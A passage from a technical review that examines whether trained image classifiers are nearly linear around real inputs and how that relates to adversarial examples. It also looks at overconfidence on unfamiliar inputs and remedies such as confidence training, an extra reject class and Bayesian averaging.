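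*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved the ReLU part of the conjecture for data whose cluster centers are exactly orthogonal. The proof follows gradient descent from small starting weights through a finite number of steps, rather than describing the limit of infinite training. Each hidden unit's weights approach an average of cluster centers, and changing an input by a length of about √(d/k) can then make the network misclassify it.

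Their remedy keeps the ReLUs but labels each training example with its cluster, not just its class. The network then learns the clusters separately, and combining its outputs gives a two-class classifier that withstands changes of order √d, the best possible. More detailed labels also made networks more robust in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Both kinds of network consist of linear pieces, so how close the boundaries are also depends on the directions that the units learn.

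Even when training moves toward the most robust boundary, it may do so extremely slowly. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied a network with a single input feature, two ReLUs and two training examples, at −1 and 1. The most robust boundary is at 0, midway between them. Once the network classifies both examples correctly, gradient descent moves the boundary toward 0, but for almost every starting point the remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

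Smorodinsky and colleagues regard this as a serious obstacle to robustness. In their example it does little harm, since a boundary at 0.1 is still 0.9 away from the nearer training point. Slow convergence also limits how far the theorems of Vardi and Frei and their colleagues apply to real networks, because those theorems describe networks after endless training. Training in practice stops much earlier, when the weights may still be far from the proportions that make the networks in the theorems fragile.

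## How nearly linear trained networks are around real images

The theorems do not establish whether a working image classifier is nearly linear around a photograph. Until recently, most of the evidence was indirect. Researchers attacked networks with methods derived from a linear approximation and counted how often the attacks worked.

### The evidence from 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on maxout networks, which are piecewise linear like ReLU networks because each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. When they changed every pixel of MNIST digits by 0.25, a maxout network got 89.4% of the images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A convolutional version got 87.15% of altered CIFAR-10 photographs wrong at ε = 0.1, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the pixel values on the scale they used. Their one-gray-level attack made GoogLeNet label a panda a gibbon.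 They took the success of such a simple method as evidence that networks behave much like linear models.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" plots a maxout network's ten class scores as one digit is moved back and forth along the FGSM direction. The curves look piecewise linear, and the wrong answers persist over a wide range of step sizes ε. But a maxout network's scores are always piecewise linear, so only the length of the straight stretches shows how close to linear the network is. The plot also extends to inputs that no longer look like digits. Any maxout network becomes linear far enough from the data, so straight stretches there don't show that the network is nearly linear around real images.

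A successful FGSM attack is only indirect evidence of linearity, because it shows that the classification changed but not how the scores changed along the way. Suppose the correct class leads by 5, and the gradient predicts that the step will cut this lead by 40. The attack succeeds whether the lead falls by 6, 40 or 100. The step on MNIST was about 64 gray levels, large enough for an attack to succeed despite such errors. A failed attack is also hard to interpret, since the gradient might point the right way and only slightly overstate the effect. A direct test has to compare the predicted change in the scores with the actual change.

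### Measuring the linear range

Szymkowiak and colleagues made this comparison for image encoders in November 2026. An encoder is the part of a network that turns an image into an embedding, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. A classifier's last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. That layer is linear, so any nonlinearity in the scores comes from the encoder.

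Each number in the embedding has its own gradient, and together these gradients predict how far and in which direction the embedding will move when the image changes. Szymkowiak and colleagues changed each image by increasing amounts and compared the actual movement with the prediction, averaging over many directions. They treat the linear range as over when the average squared length of the movement is off by more than a factor of 0.9 (about 5% in length), or when the average cosine of the angle between the actual and predicted movements falls below 0.9 (an angle of about 26°).

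The experiment used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, one per class, and 2,048 random directions for each. The changes came in 17 sizes, from 0.0066 to 66 gray levels. These are root-mean-square sizes, so a random change of one gray level alters some pixels by more than that and others by less. The procedure was also tested on artificial encoders for which the right answer could be calculated. It detected no departure from linearity in an exactly linear encoder, and its results for two curved ones were within 2% of the calculated values.

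The seven main encoders differ in design and training. ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S/16 learned to classify labeled photographs, DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-V2-T learned from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP 2 learned to match images with text. The table gives their median linear ranges in gray levels. The looser tolerance allows the squared length to be off by a factor of two and the cosine to fall to 0.5.

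| Encoder | Random directions | Random directions, looser tolerance | Most sensitive direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.007 or less |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.027 |
| ViT-S/16 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.007 or less |
| DINOv2 | 0.31 | 1.23 | 0.035 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-T | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.013 |
| CLIP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.007 or less |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.007 or less |

These ranges are very short. Ordinary image files round a photograph's brightness values to whole gray levels, which changes them by about 0.29 gray levels. That change exceeds the median linear range in random directions for six of the seven encoders. Even with the looser tolerance, only DINOv2 stays roughly linear for a full gray level.

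The result does not depend much on the choice of images or the kind of random change. For the three encoders trained on labels, the median range was between 0.07 and 0.20 gray levels on three other image collections, including one of computer-generated pictures. When Szymkowiak and colleagues restricted the changes to smooth patterns or to fine-grained ones, the median range stayed between 0.07 and 0.40 gray levels.

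### What happens beyond the linear range

When an image is changed in a random direction, its embedding at first moves farther than the gradient predicts. The excess is greatest for changes between 0.66 and 3.7 gray levels, where the embedding moves about 1.1 times the predicted distance in ResNet-50 and 2.8 times in CLIP. For larger changes, it moves less than predicted.

The most sensitive direction is the one in which the gradients predict the largest movement, about 130 to 220 times as large as in a random direction. The actual movement in this direction is smaller than predicted even for small changes to the image. At 1.17 gray levels, it was only about 2% of the predicted length in CLIP and 18% in DINOv2, with the other encoders in between.

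The linear explanation relies on aligned changes having a much larger effect than random ones, and in a linear model the ratio between the two effects is the same for changes of every size. In CLIP, the gradients predict at most 220 times as much movement in the most sensitive direction as in a random one. At around one gray level, the actual movement in the sensitive direction is only 2% of its prediction, which is at most about five times the prediction for a random direction. Actual movements in random directions also exceed their prediction at that size, which lowers the ratio further. CLIP has therefore lost most of its special sensitivity in this direction, while DINOv2 keeps much more of it. However, an attacker only needs to change the difference between two scores, so the direction they would choose may not be the one to which the embedding as a whole is most sensitive.

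The embedding can also respond to changes that the gradients predict will have no effect. ResNet-50 maps an image of 150,528 numbers to an embedding of 2,048, so its gradients predict no response to changes along at least 98.6% of the dimensions of the input space. Szymkowiak and colleagues changed images only in these directions. In trained encoders, once the change reached about one gray level, the embedding usually moved as much as the gradients predict for a random direction.

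Recomputing the gradients at points along the path in four of the encoders shows why the predictions fail. As the image moves away in a random direction, the embedding moves faster but keeps changing direction. In the three encoders trained on labels, it has turned by about 60° on average after roughly a third of a gray level. At first the extra speed has the larger effect, so the embedding travels farther than predicted. Later it has turned so much that its movements partly cancel.

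A ResNet-50 uses ReLUs, so it is exactly linear within each of many flat-sided regions of input space. Its short linear range means that even a tiny change moves a photograph across enough regions, with different enough slopes, to make a linear approximation inaccurate. A network can therefore be made of linear pieces without behaving linearly over the distances that matter to an attacker.

### How training shortens the range

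The theorems on random networks depend on the gradient staying nearly constant around the input. Szymkowiak and colleagues measured three untrained encoders, and two had long linear ranges, with medians of 13.2 gray levels for ConvNeXt-T and 6.9 for ViT-S/16. Training shortened ConvNeXt-T's range to about one hundredth of its original length and ViT-S/16's to about one fortieth. ResNet-50's range was already short before training, at 0.26 gray levels, and fell to 0.15 afterward.

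The range shortens mostly early in training. In a ConvNeXt-T trained for 128 passes through ImageNet, the median range was still above 13 gray levels a third of the way through the first pass. It was 1.4 by the end of that pass and 0.17 at the end of training.

In ResNets with between 8 and 218 layers on CIFAR-10, the linear range before training was inversely proportional to the number of layers. This is broadly consistent with theorems whose guarantees weaken with depth. After training, the linear range was nearly the same at every depth. A theorem about a network at its starting weights may therefore be a poor guide to how linear that network is after training.

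The length of the linear range also depends on what the network learns. In networks trained on shuffled CIFAR-10 labels, which they could only memorize, the range was 2.5 times as long with ReLUs and 3.2 times as long with GELUs as in networks trained on the true labels. The networks had the same design apart from the type of unit. It is not yet clear what sets the length of the range, but even adversarial training leaves it below one gray level.

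### A step to the predicted boundary

The short linear range would matter little if the decision boundary lay within it. Szymkowiak and colleagues tested whether it does using DeepFool, an attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016. DeepFool treats the network as a linear classifier. For each wrong class, it divides the gap between that class's score and the top score by the length of the gap's gradient. In a linear model, the result is exactly the distance to the boundary between the two classes. DeepFool then moves the image toward the nearest predicted boundary, going 2% farther than the predicted distance to make sure of crossing it. If the network's answer hasn't changed, DeepFool recomputes the gradients and repeats.

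The first step would always change the label in a linear classifier, but on four ImageNet classifiers it did so for only 8.5% to 39.4% of the images.

This is a strict test of the linear formula. Because the step goes only 2% beyond the predicted boundary, it normally fails if the gap between the scores closes by less than 98% of the predicted amount. The gap typically closed most of the way, with medians between 66% and 94% of the prediction for the four classifiers. A few more steps were usually enough to cross the boundary. The median number of steps was one where the first step fell within the linear range, and three or four where it was more than ten times as long as the range.

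The first step was also tiny, with a median size between 0.06 and 0.13 gray levels. The median linear range in the same direction was at most 0.04. In 77% to 90% of the images, the predicted boundary was beyond the linear range, though often not far beyond it. Steps longer than the range changed the label in 0.2% to 6% of cases in three of the classifiers, and in 25.5% of cases in ConvNeXt-T. Steps within the range changed the label in 57% to 90% of cases. They could still fail because the range allows a 5% error in length, which is more than the 2% margin.

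The gradient at the image gives the right general direction to the boundary and roughly the right distance, even though these classifiers are not linear all the way there. If the gap closes by 66% of the predicted amount, its average slope along the step is 66% of the slope at the start. This is close to the two-thirds that Daniely and Mehalel's argument for random networks requires, although in their argument the slope stays that steep over a longer distance.

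The distances are also about as small as the random-network theory suggests. The theorems' scale, |x|/√d, is about a third of a gray level per pixel for images of this size, and the predicted boundaries were at about a fifth to two-fifths of that scale. As in a fragile linear model, the boundary is close because the gap between the scores is small compared with its slope. The DeepFool results do not show why training leaves the slope so steep.

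### One step against many

Iterative attacks are stronger than FGSM against networks, but in a linear model they can do no better under the same cap on each feature, because the gradient is constant. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, notes that FGSM underestimates how vulnerable networks are. Researchers now usually test networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues proposed in 2017. PGD takes many small FGSM steps and, after each one, reduces any pixel change larger than ε to ε.

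Critics of the linear explanation cite this advantage of iterative attacks, and they are right that it requires the gradient to change within the distance the attack covers. The DeepFool test shows the same effect, since the first step usually fails and later ones succeed. However, both kinds of attack follow the gradient. If the gradient at each point had little to do with where the boundary is, more steps would not help much either.

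How often a single step succeeds depends on how large it is compared with the predicted distance to the boundary. If the linear formula puts the boundary 0.1 gray levels away and an attacker takes a step of one full gray level, the step works as long as the gap between the scores closes by at least a tenth of the predicted amount. FGSM can therefore succeed even when the linear prediction is off by a factor of nearly ten. It can also fail against a network whose boundary is very close, if the gap stops closing early enough in the step.

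ODIN, a method for detecting images unlike the training data, changes an image by one step along the sign of a gradient, as FGSM does, but in the direction that raises the network's confidence. The step is 0.357 gray levels, which Szymkowiak and colleagues found to be typically 3 to 24 times as long as the linear range in that direction. The logarithm of the confidence rose in at least 97.8% of the images, but in the median it rose by only 31% to 64% of the amount a linear model predicts.

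Durgule followed PGD attacks step by step on a small convolutional network that classifies 28 by 28 pixel pictures of clothing. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.1, or about 26 gray levels. The network classified 91.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, but none of 10,000 under attack. It typically failed after the first of 20 steps, although part of the change came before that step because each attack began from a random point within the allowed range. The later steps were mostly unnecessary against an ordinary network when such large changes were allowed.

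Durgule also measured how much the gradient turned between steps, a rough gauge of curvature along the attack. In the ordinary network, successive gradients were moderately aligned at first and less so later. Two adversarially trained networks differed sharply. At the first step, the average cosine between gradients was 0.76 for the network trained with changes of up to 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained with changes of up to 0.2. Yet their accuracy under the attack used to measure these gradients was almost the same, at 73% and 75%. The network with the steadier gradient was therefore not noticeably easier or harder to fool, though two small networks of one design are too few to support a general rule.

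### The shape of the boundary

A linear classifier also has flat boundaries, and Paiton and colleagues measured whether trained networks have flat boundaries near real images. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, they found the nearest point on the boundary, then repeatedly searched for the nearest point in a direction at right angles to all the previous ones, until they had 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next. In a network with ordinary training, moving an image by a length of 0.5, or about 2.3 gray levels, even in the tenth direction, was enough to change the network's answer for every image.

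A linear classifier with ten classes has nine boundaries around any image, one for each wrong class. A change at right angles to the gradients of all nine score gaps never alters its answer, so an exact search would run out of directions after nine at most. Finding 50 suggests that a network's boundaries bend, though some of the extra directions could have arisen because the search was approximate and had to keep every pixel value between 0 and 1.

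Their direct measurements of curvature agree. Because curvature depends on second derivatives, they replaced the networks' ReLUs with smooth units. They then calculated how the boundary bends in every direction at points near 50 of the images. At every point, the boundary curved toward the image in some directions and away from it in others. In networks with ordinary training, the average curvature tended to be away from the image.

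The decision boundary was more curved between an image and an adversarial example than between two real images. Near adversarial examples, it was also more curved in directions where the boundary was close than in random directions. A flat approximation is therefore least accurate in the directions an attacker is most likely to use. Similarly, an encoder's linear range is shortest in its most sensitive direction. But a curved boundary can still be close, and an attack can follow the curve by recomputing the gradient.

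### Larger images

According to the argument from many small changes, networks should become easier to fool as the number of features n grows. This doesn't follow if the gap between the scores grows too, an objection Tanay and Griffin raised for linear models.

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues proved a version of the prediction for networks at their starting weights. With the usual random weights, each of the n slopes is about 1/√n in size, so their absolute values add up to about √n. An attacker who can change each pixel only by a limited amount can exploit this sum, which grows with image size in many standard architectures. In their experiments, the effect persisted after training but was weaker with stronger regularization.

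Researchers can also keep the image size fixed and vary how many dimensions the attacker may change. In a linear model, the attacker can use only the part of the gradient that lies within those dimensions. For k randomly chosen dimensions out of n, that part is typically √(k/n) times as long as the whole gradient, so an attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions needs a change ten times as long. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that the success of iterative attacks on trained networks follows this pattern, including on images with 150,528 features. This supports the linear account, because the formula comes from a linear model and requires no knowledge of the network. However, these results test how vulnerability scales with k, not whether the network's response is a straight line.

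Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test of image size in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They prepared three collections of images (vegetable seeds, dishes of food and the output of ten image generators) at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They made these versions by shrinking large images, so the bigger versions contain more detail, unlike the small digits that Tanay and Griffin had enlarged. They trained 192 networks, each at a single size, using four designs and four training regimes, three of which included a defense against attacks.

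For each network, they ran an iterative attack and recorded the mean squared change per pixel enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. They compared the most robust network at each image size. From the smallest images to the largest, the mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the image generators.

These factors apply to the squared change per pixel, whereas the distance to the boundary is the total length of the change. The number of pixels rises 39-fold between the two sizes. If the change per pixel had stayed the same, as Tanay and Griffin's argument implies, the distance would have grown by a factor of √39, or 6.25. For the most robust networks, it grew by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.7. The score gap may therefore have grown relative to the gradient, but not nearly enough to cancel the effect of the additional pixels.

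Undefended networks varied more. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the typical change per pixel needed on food images fell from 0.94 to 0.33 gray levels, so the total length of the change roughly doubled. When the task was to tell image generators apart, the change per pixel fell from 0.67 to 0.06 gray levels, and the total length nearly halved. That task probably depends on faint traces in fine detail, which would make the larger images especially easy to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect may be stronger where a classifier relies on weaker cues.

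The trend fits the linear account, but theorems about high-dimensional geometry also predict that adversarial examples become easier to find as images grow, whatever the classifier. Those theorems, however, assume that each class is spread widely over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class occupies and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as pixels are added. With their estimates, the best-known theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The researchers leave open whether the cause lies in the data, the geometry or the design of the networks.

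### Language models

No one seems to have published a linear range for language models comparable to the one for image encoders. Szymkowiak and colleagues point out that their method would work on other models with continuous inputs and outputs, but that it is not yet known whether the ranges would be as short. Text is not continuous, so measuring the range in a language model would require altering the lists of numbers that represent words inside it.

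*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) studies Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. For a given text, it treats certain nonlinear parts of the model as constants and obtains a matrix that reproduces the model's output with an error of about one part in a million. The ordinary gradient does not reproduce the output. The paper calls the matrix's match local linearity, but the same matrix may not work for nearby inputs, so the result does not show how nearly linear the model is around that text.

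The function x² shows the difference. If we treat one of its two factors as a constant at x = 3, we get the formula 3·x, which correctly gives 9. At x = 4, the same formula gives 12 instead of 16. It is wrong even for very small changes, because the true slope at x = 3 is 6, not 3.

*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) proves a bound on the error of the linear prediction for every change to a model's internal values up to a given size. The bound depends on a constant that limits how sharply the model's response can curve within that range, and the theorem assumes that such a constant exists. Someone would have to measure the curvature of a particular language model to use the bound to find how far it stays nearly linear.

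## What trained networks do with unfamiliar inputs

A theorem shows that in nearly all ReLU networks, confidence approaches 1 as an input moves far enough from the training data, but it doesn't establish how far that is or whether real inputs ever get there. In experiments, trained networks are often nearly certain about meaningless noise, but they tend to be less confident about unfamiliar photographs and text than about familiar ones.

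### Pure noise

Goodfellow and colleagues gave digit classifiers 10,000 inputs of noise, each made of 784 independent values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. None of these inputs shows a digit, so they counted any class probability above 50% as a mistake. A maxout network made this mistake on 98.35% of the inputs, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A linear softmax classifier made it on 59.8%, with an average confidence of 70.8%, and an RBF network never did. A convolutional maxout network for CIFAR-10 photographs made it on 93.4% of similar inputs.

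The RBF network and the linear classifier behaved as the claim about inputs far from the training data predicts. But the maxout network, which is not exactly linear, did much worse than the linear classifier, so a model's overconfidence depends on how steep its slopes are as well as on how linear it is.

The softmax function was part of the problem because it forces the ten probabilities to add up to 1. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave the maxout network ten separate logistic outputs, which can all be low at once, its error rate on noise fell to 68%. Its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 87.9%.

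The noise was also larger than any digit. Brightness in MNIST runs from 0 to 1, and only about a third of values from this normal distribution fall in that range. A typical noise vector has length 28, while a typical digit vector has length 9.

### Noise and photographs within the image range

Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a network classified it with 99.9% confidence. They started with images of random values between 0 and 1 and multiplied every value by a growing factor. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 28.1 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers). On MNIST, a factor of 1.5 gives the noise a length of about 24, not far from that of Goodfellow and colleagues' noise.

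Scaling pushes many pixel values above the maximum brightness. When Hein and colleagues lowered these values to the maximum, the networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the images. At a scaling factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values end up at full brightness, which leaves a nearly white image with darker specks. Limiting brightness to the valid range therefore doesn't rule out high confidence on meaningless images.

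They also tested images that were valid from the start. Some came from other collections, and others were noise made from random values or shuffled pixels and then blurred. They then adjusted the noise with an iterative attack that raised the network's confidence and could change each value by up to 0.3, or about 77 gray levels. The results still looked like noise. The table gives the networks' average confidence.

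| Trained on | Test images of the same kind | Other image collections | Blurred noise | Adjusted noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 49–82% | 46% | 100% |
| SVHN | 98% | 72–73% | 72% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 74–80% | 83% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75% | 53–59% | 61% | 100% |

The networks were less confident about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones, but still far too confident. The CIFAR-10 network has no class for house numbers, yet its average confidence on them was 80%. A confidence threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images would also accept 78% of the house numbers.

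A search was enough to find inputs that networks classified with near-certainty. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that changing random noise by a single gradient step can make a network assign it to a chosen class. Across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, this succeeded in 75.3% of attempts on average, but in only 24.7% for airplanes, the hardest class.

### Drift toward a constant prediction

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a pattern in how predictions change on unfamiliar inputs by comparing them with the best constant guess, the single answer that would give the lowest training loss if a network had to ignore its input. For an ordinary classifier, this guess is the share of each class in the training data, or 10% each for ten equally common classes. For a network that predicts a number and trains on squared error, it is the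 average of the training answers.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on changed versions of the data, such as sketches instead of photographs, skin images from other countries and product reviews by other customers. The networks included ResNets and DistilBERT, a small transformer for text. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's predictions came to the best constant guess, which is the single prediction that gives the lowest average loss on the training data if the input is ignored.

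For a classifier, this could just mean that all the scores shrink toward zero, which also makes the probabilities more equal. Kang and colleagues therefore trained networks to predict a number and a margin of uncertainty. The best constant guess for such a network has a wide margin, because it must cover all the training answers. As the inputs became less familiar, the predicted margin grew, which shrinking outputs would not explain.

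The trend is an average over whole test sets, so the prediction for any particular input may not be cautious. Predictions also move toward the constant guess but may not reach it, as shown by the 80% confidence on house numbers that Hein and colleagues reported. In the test on product reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that were misclassified, to make the shift larger. This may exaggerate the drift, since classifiers are often less confident when they are wrong.

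### Why the constants take over

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by weights and adds constants. Kang and colleagues measured the size of the product in networks trained on digits and photographs. In later layers, it shrank as they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs.

Kang and colleagues attribute this drift toward a constant output to the network's weights, which respond strongly in only a few directions. Signals from familiar inputs lie mostly along these directions. A signal from an unfamiliar input lies more outside them, so less of it gets through. The signal weakens from layer to layer, until the network's constant terms largely determine the output. When Kang and colleagues replaced the signal near the end of a network with zero, the output was close to the best constant guess. They saw similar trends in a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and in smaller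 networks with batch normalization, layer normalization or neither.

In a linear softmax classifier, for example, an input at right angles to every class's weights gets scores equal to the classes' constant terms. If two classes make up 80% and 20% of the training data, and their constants are the logarithms of these shares, the classifier gives the input probabilities of 80% and 20%.

*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) reports that constant terms drive networks toward the best constant guess, the average answer, at the start of training. Kang and colleagues analyzed a simplified deep ReLU network with two classes, labeled 1 and −1, and a single constant at the end. As training continues, that constant becomes proportional to the sum of the labels of the examples with the smallest margins, so it reflects the class balance of the whole training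 set only if those few examples have a similar balance.

Predictions don't always drift toward the constant guess. FGSM examples are easier to tell apart from the training data than ordinary digits are, but a digit classifier's predictions on them were further from the constant guess, and its internal signals were larger. Kang and colleagues suggest that an attack aligns the signals more closely with the weights.

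The other exception, which involved no attacker, was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. When researchers added impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over an image, the network gave higher ages and moved away from the constant guess. They suspect that it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar change can therefore line up with the weights by accident.

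### Size and alignment

The two sets of results are compatible because a score depends on both the size of an input and its alignment with the weights. For a linear model,

w·x = |w| |x| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the weights and the input. Suppose the weights have length 2, the constant is zero, and a familiar image of 784 pixels has length 10 and a cosine of 0.3. Its score is 6 and the confidence is 99.8%. An unfamiliar image of the same length with a cosine of 0.03 scores 0.6, for a confidence of 65%.

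Either of two changes makes the model as confident about the unfamiliar image as about the familiar one. Multiplying every pixel by ten raises the score to 6 without improving the alignment. Hein and colleagues' theorem describes this case, in which even a poorly aligned input gets a high score if it is scaled up enough. Adding a change of length 2.7 along the weights also raises the score to 6, and a search for high confidence finds changes of this kind. If the weights are equally large for every pixel, the added change shifts each pixel by about 25 gray levels.

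Kang and colleagues' shifted photographs stay within the range of valid images, and most line up less well with the weights than familiar images do. In a deep network, alignment matters at every layer, so a single angle describes it only roughly. Rocha and colleagues also treat the two findings as applying under different conditions.

Ziomek and colleagues suggest another reason why networks with many input features may not show explosive growth in practice. An infinitely wide ReLU network's predictions are determined by a measure of similarity between inputs. With very many features, this measure is nearly constant until the input becomes quite large, so many unfamiliar inputs may lie where the growth has barely begun.

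Low confidence on naturally unfamiliar inputs gives little protection against adversarial examples, because an attacker chooses the direction of the change.

### Training for low confidence

One remedy is to train the network to have low confidence on random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a maxout network and reduced its error rate on random noise to zero, without making it worse at recognizing digits. But changing the noise by a single gradient step could still cause the network to make a confident mistake.

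Hein and colleagues encountered the same problem and used two training methods to reduce it. In the first, half of each training batch consists of noise images, and the loss increases with the network's confidence on those images. In the second, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), an iterative attack first adjusts each noise image to raise the network's confidence, and training then lowers the confidence on the adjusted image.

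On CIFAR-10, both methods reduced the average confidence on blurred noise to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes. On adjusted noise, confidence was still 98.5% with the first method but only 11% with ACET. Neither method increased the error rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

The benefit of ACET carried over to only some unfamiliar photographs. Average confidence fell from 80% to 26% on house numbers but stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images. ACET networks are still ReLU networks, so the theorem still applies to them. The median factor by which noise had to grow rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST, but didn't change on CIFAR-100.

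ACET also lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on adversarial examples from 100% to 63%, although training had included no adversarial examples made from photographs. Hein and colleagues had hoped for this because adversarial examples typically lie off the data, but they found it somewhat unexpected because such examples are so close to real images. The result is some evidence that the problems far from the data and near it are related in practice. Lower confidence can help a system reject an adversarial example, but it doesn't correct the classification.

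Kang and colleagues propose using the drift toward a constant instead of training against it. In their example, a network may classify a CIFAR-10 image or abstain. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining earns 0. Choosing a class without looking at the image earns −3.5 points on average, so the best constant prediction of the rewards favors abstaining. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as images became noisier. An ordinary classifier with an option to abstain almost never did, because abstaining is never the correct label in its training data. The method depends on the drift, so it can fail on inputs that line up with the weights.

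### An extra class

Rashid and colleagues gave networks an extra "none of these" class, whose score grows with the squares of the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. They trained this class on 300,000 miscellaneous images and tested it on noise and on realistic unfamiliar images. For comparison, they trained an ordinary extra class, with a linear score, on the same miscellaneous images. They also tested outlier exposure, which trains a network to give every class the same probability on such images, and a method that fits bell-shaped distributions to the network's internal signals.

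The table shows their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each method, they set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar inputs it also accepted, so lower numbers are better. The last column is an average over six test sets, most of which consist of images from other collections.

| Method | Noise multiplied by 10,000 | Unfamiliar inputs of ordinary size |
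|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 51% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 12% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 6% |
| Bell-shaped distributions | 0% | 38% |
| Extra class with squares | 0% | 6% |

Success on one test is weak evidence of success on the other. The squares make the extra class reliable on enormous inputs, but the ordinary extra class did just as well on inputs of ordinary size, where the miscellaneous images probably matter more. The ordinary extra class was also erratic far from the data. It accepted 20% of the noise on average over five training runs, and the reported spread suggests that one network accepted all of it and the other four accepted none.

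### Averaging over possible weights

Ordinary training produces a single set of weights, though many others would fit the data about as well. A Bayesian treatment averages the predictions of all of them, giving more weight to those that fit better. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, approximate this collection by a bell-shaped distribution centered on the trained weights. If an input's score has mean m and variance v over this distribution, the confidence with two classes is about

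σ(|m| / √(1 + πv/8)).

As an input moves away from the data, its mean score over the possible weights grows, but so does the spread of those scores. Suppose that at distance t the mean is 2t and the standard deviation is t. At t = 1, averaging over the possible weights gives a confidence of 84%, compared with 88% for the trained weights alone. At t = 10, averaging gives 96%, and the figure never goes much higher at larger distances, while the trained weights alone give a confidence within a few billionths of 1.

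For two classes, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence has a limit below 1, even if only the last layer gets this treatment. The limit can still be high, as in this example. Widening the distribution lowers the limit but also makes the network less confident about familiar images. When they applied the last-layer version to networks that separate two CIFAR-10 classes, average confidence fell from 98.9% to 50.6% on noise multiplied by 100, and from 96.3% to 76.4% on ordinary test images.

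Results with more classes were less consistent. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer version reduced a ten-class CIFAR-10 network's average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%, but left an MNIST network's at 99.9%. Applying the method to every layer lowered the MNIST network's confidence to 55.6%, but was much slower: predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set took about 151 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for the last-layer version and 1.2 for the plain network.

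In the two-class formula, the probability is 50% exactly where the trained network's score is zero, so the method doesn't move the decision boundary. It corrects the problem far from the training data, but adversarial examples can cross the boundary as easily as before.

### When distance is a poor guide

Lower confidence far from the data is not always an improvement. Rocha and colleagues studied a wave pattern that depends on distance from a center. A model that had recovered the exact rule could determine the answers to 56.3% of the distant test questions from the training data. Ensembles of networks gave confident wrong answers to these questions. Methods that judge uncertainty by distance from the data rated the same questions the most uncertain, even though they were answerable.

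Capping the size of predictions can help on realistic shifts. Ziomek and colleagues trained small networks to estimate age from features of face photographs, then tested them on an ethnic category that was missing from the training data. All the networks did about equally well on the categories in the training data, but those with a layer norm did clearly better on the missing one. Even the best version lost much of its accuracy, with an R² of 0.68 on the familiar categories and 0.47 on the new one.

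TabPFN and TabICL are transformers that take a table of labeled examples as input and classify new rows without further training. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) warn that these models can fail silently when the new rows differ from the examples. The researchers also derive, under certain assumptions, that rows very far from the examples all get the same prediction.

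One method for detecting harmful shifts in data briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new rows while still classifying a set of known examples correctly. These two goals conflict less on unfamiliar rows, because the model is less certain about them than about familiar ones, so it makes smaller errors on the known examples. An unusually small error triggers a warning. On 14 datasets, the method detected harmful shifts as well as or better than existing methods and gave fewer false alarms about harmless shifts.

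Nguyen and colleagues prove that the method works when the shift is extreme enough. They checked the theorem's condition on ten datasets with realistic shifts, and the condition failed on all ten. The weaker conflict that the proof relies on appeared on nine.

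## What happens when a model is made more or less linear

Researchers have made some networks more linear and others less linear, and most of the results contradict the prediction that linearity makes a network easier to fool. The methods that reliably make networks harder to fool tend to straighten the loss around each training example. They also make the loss less steep, so the results don't show that straightness alone protects a network.

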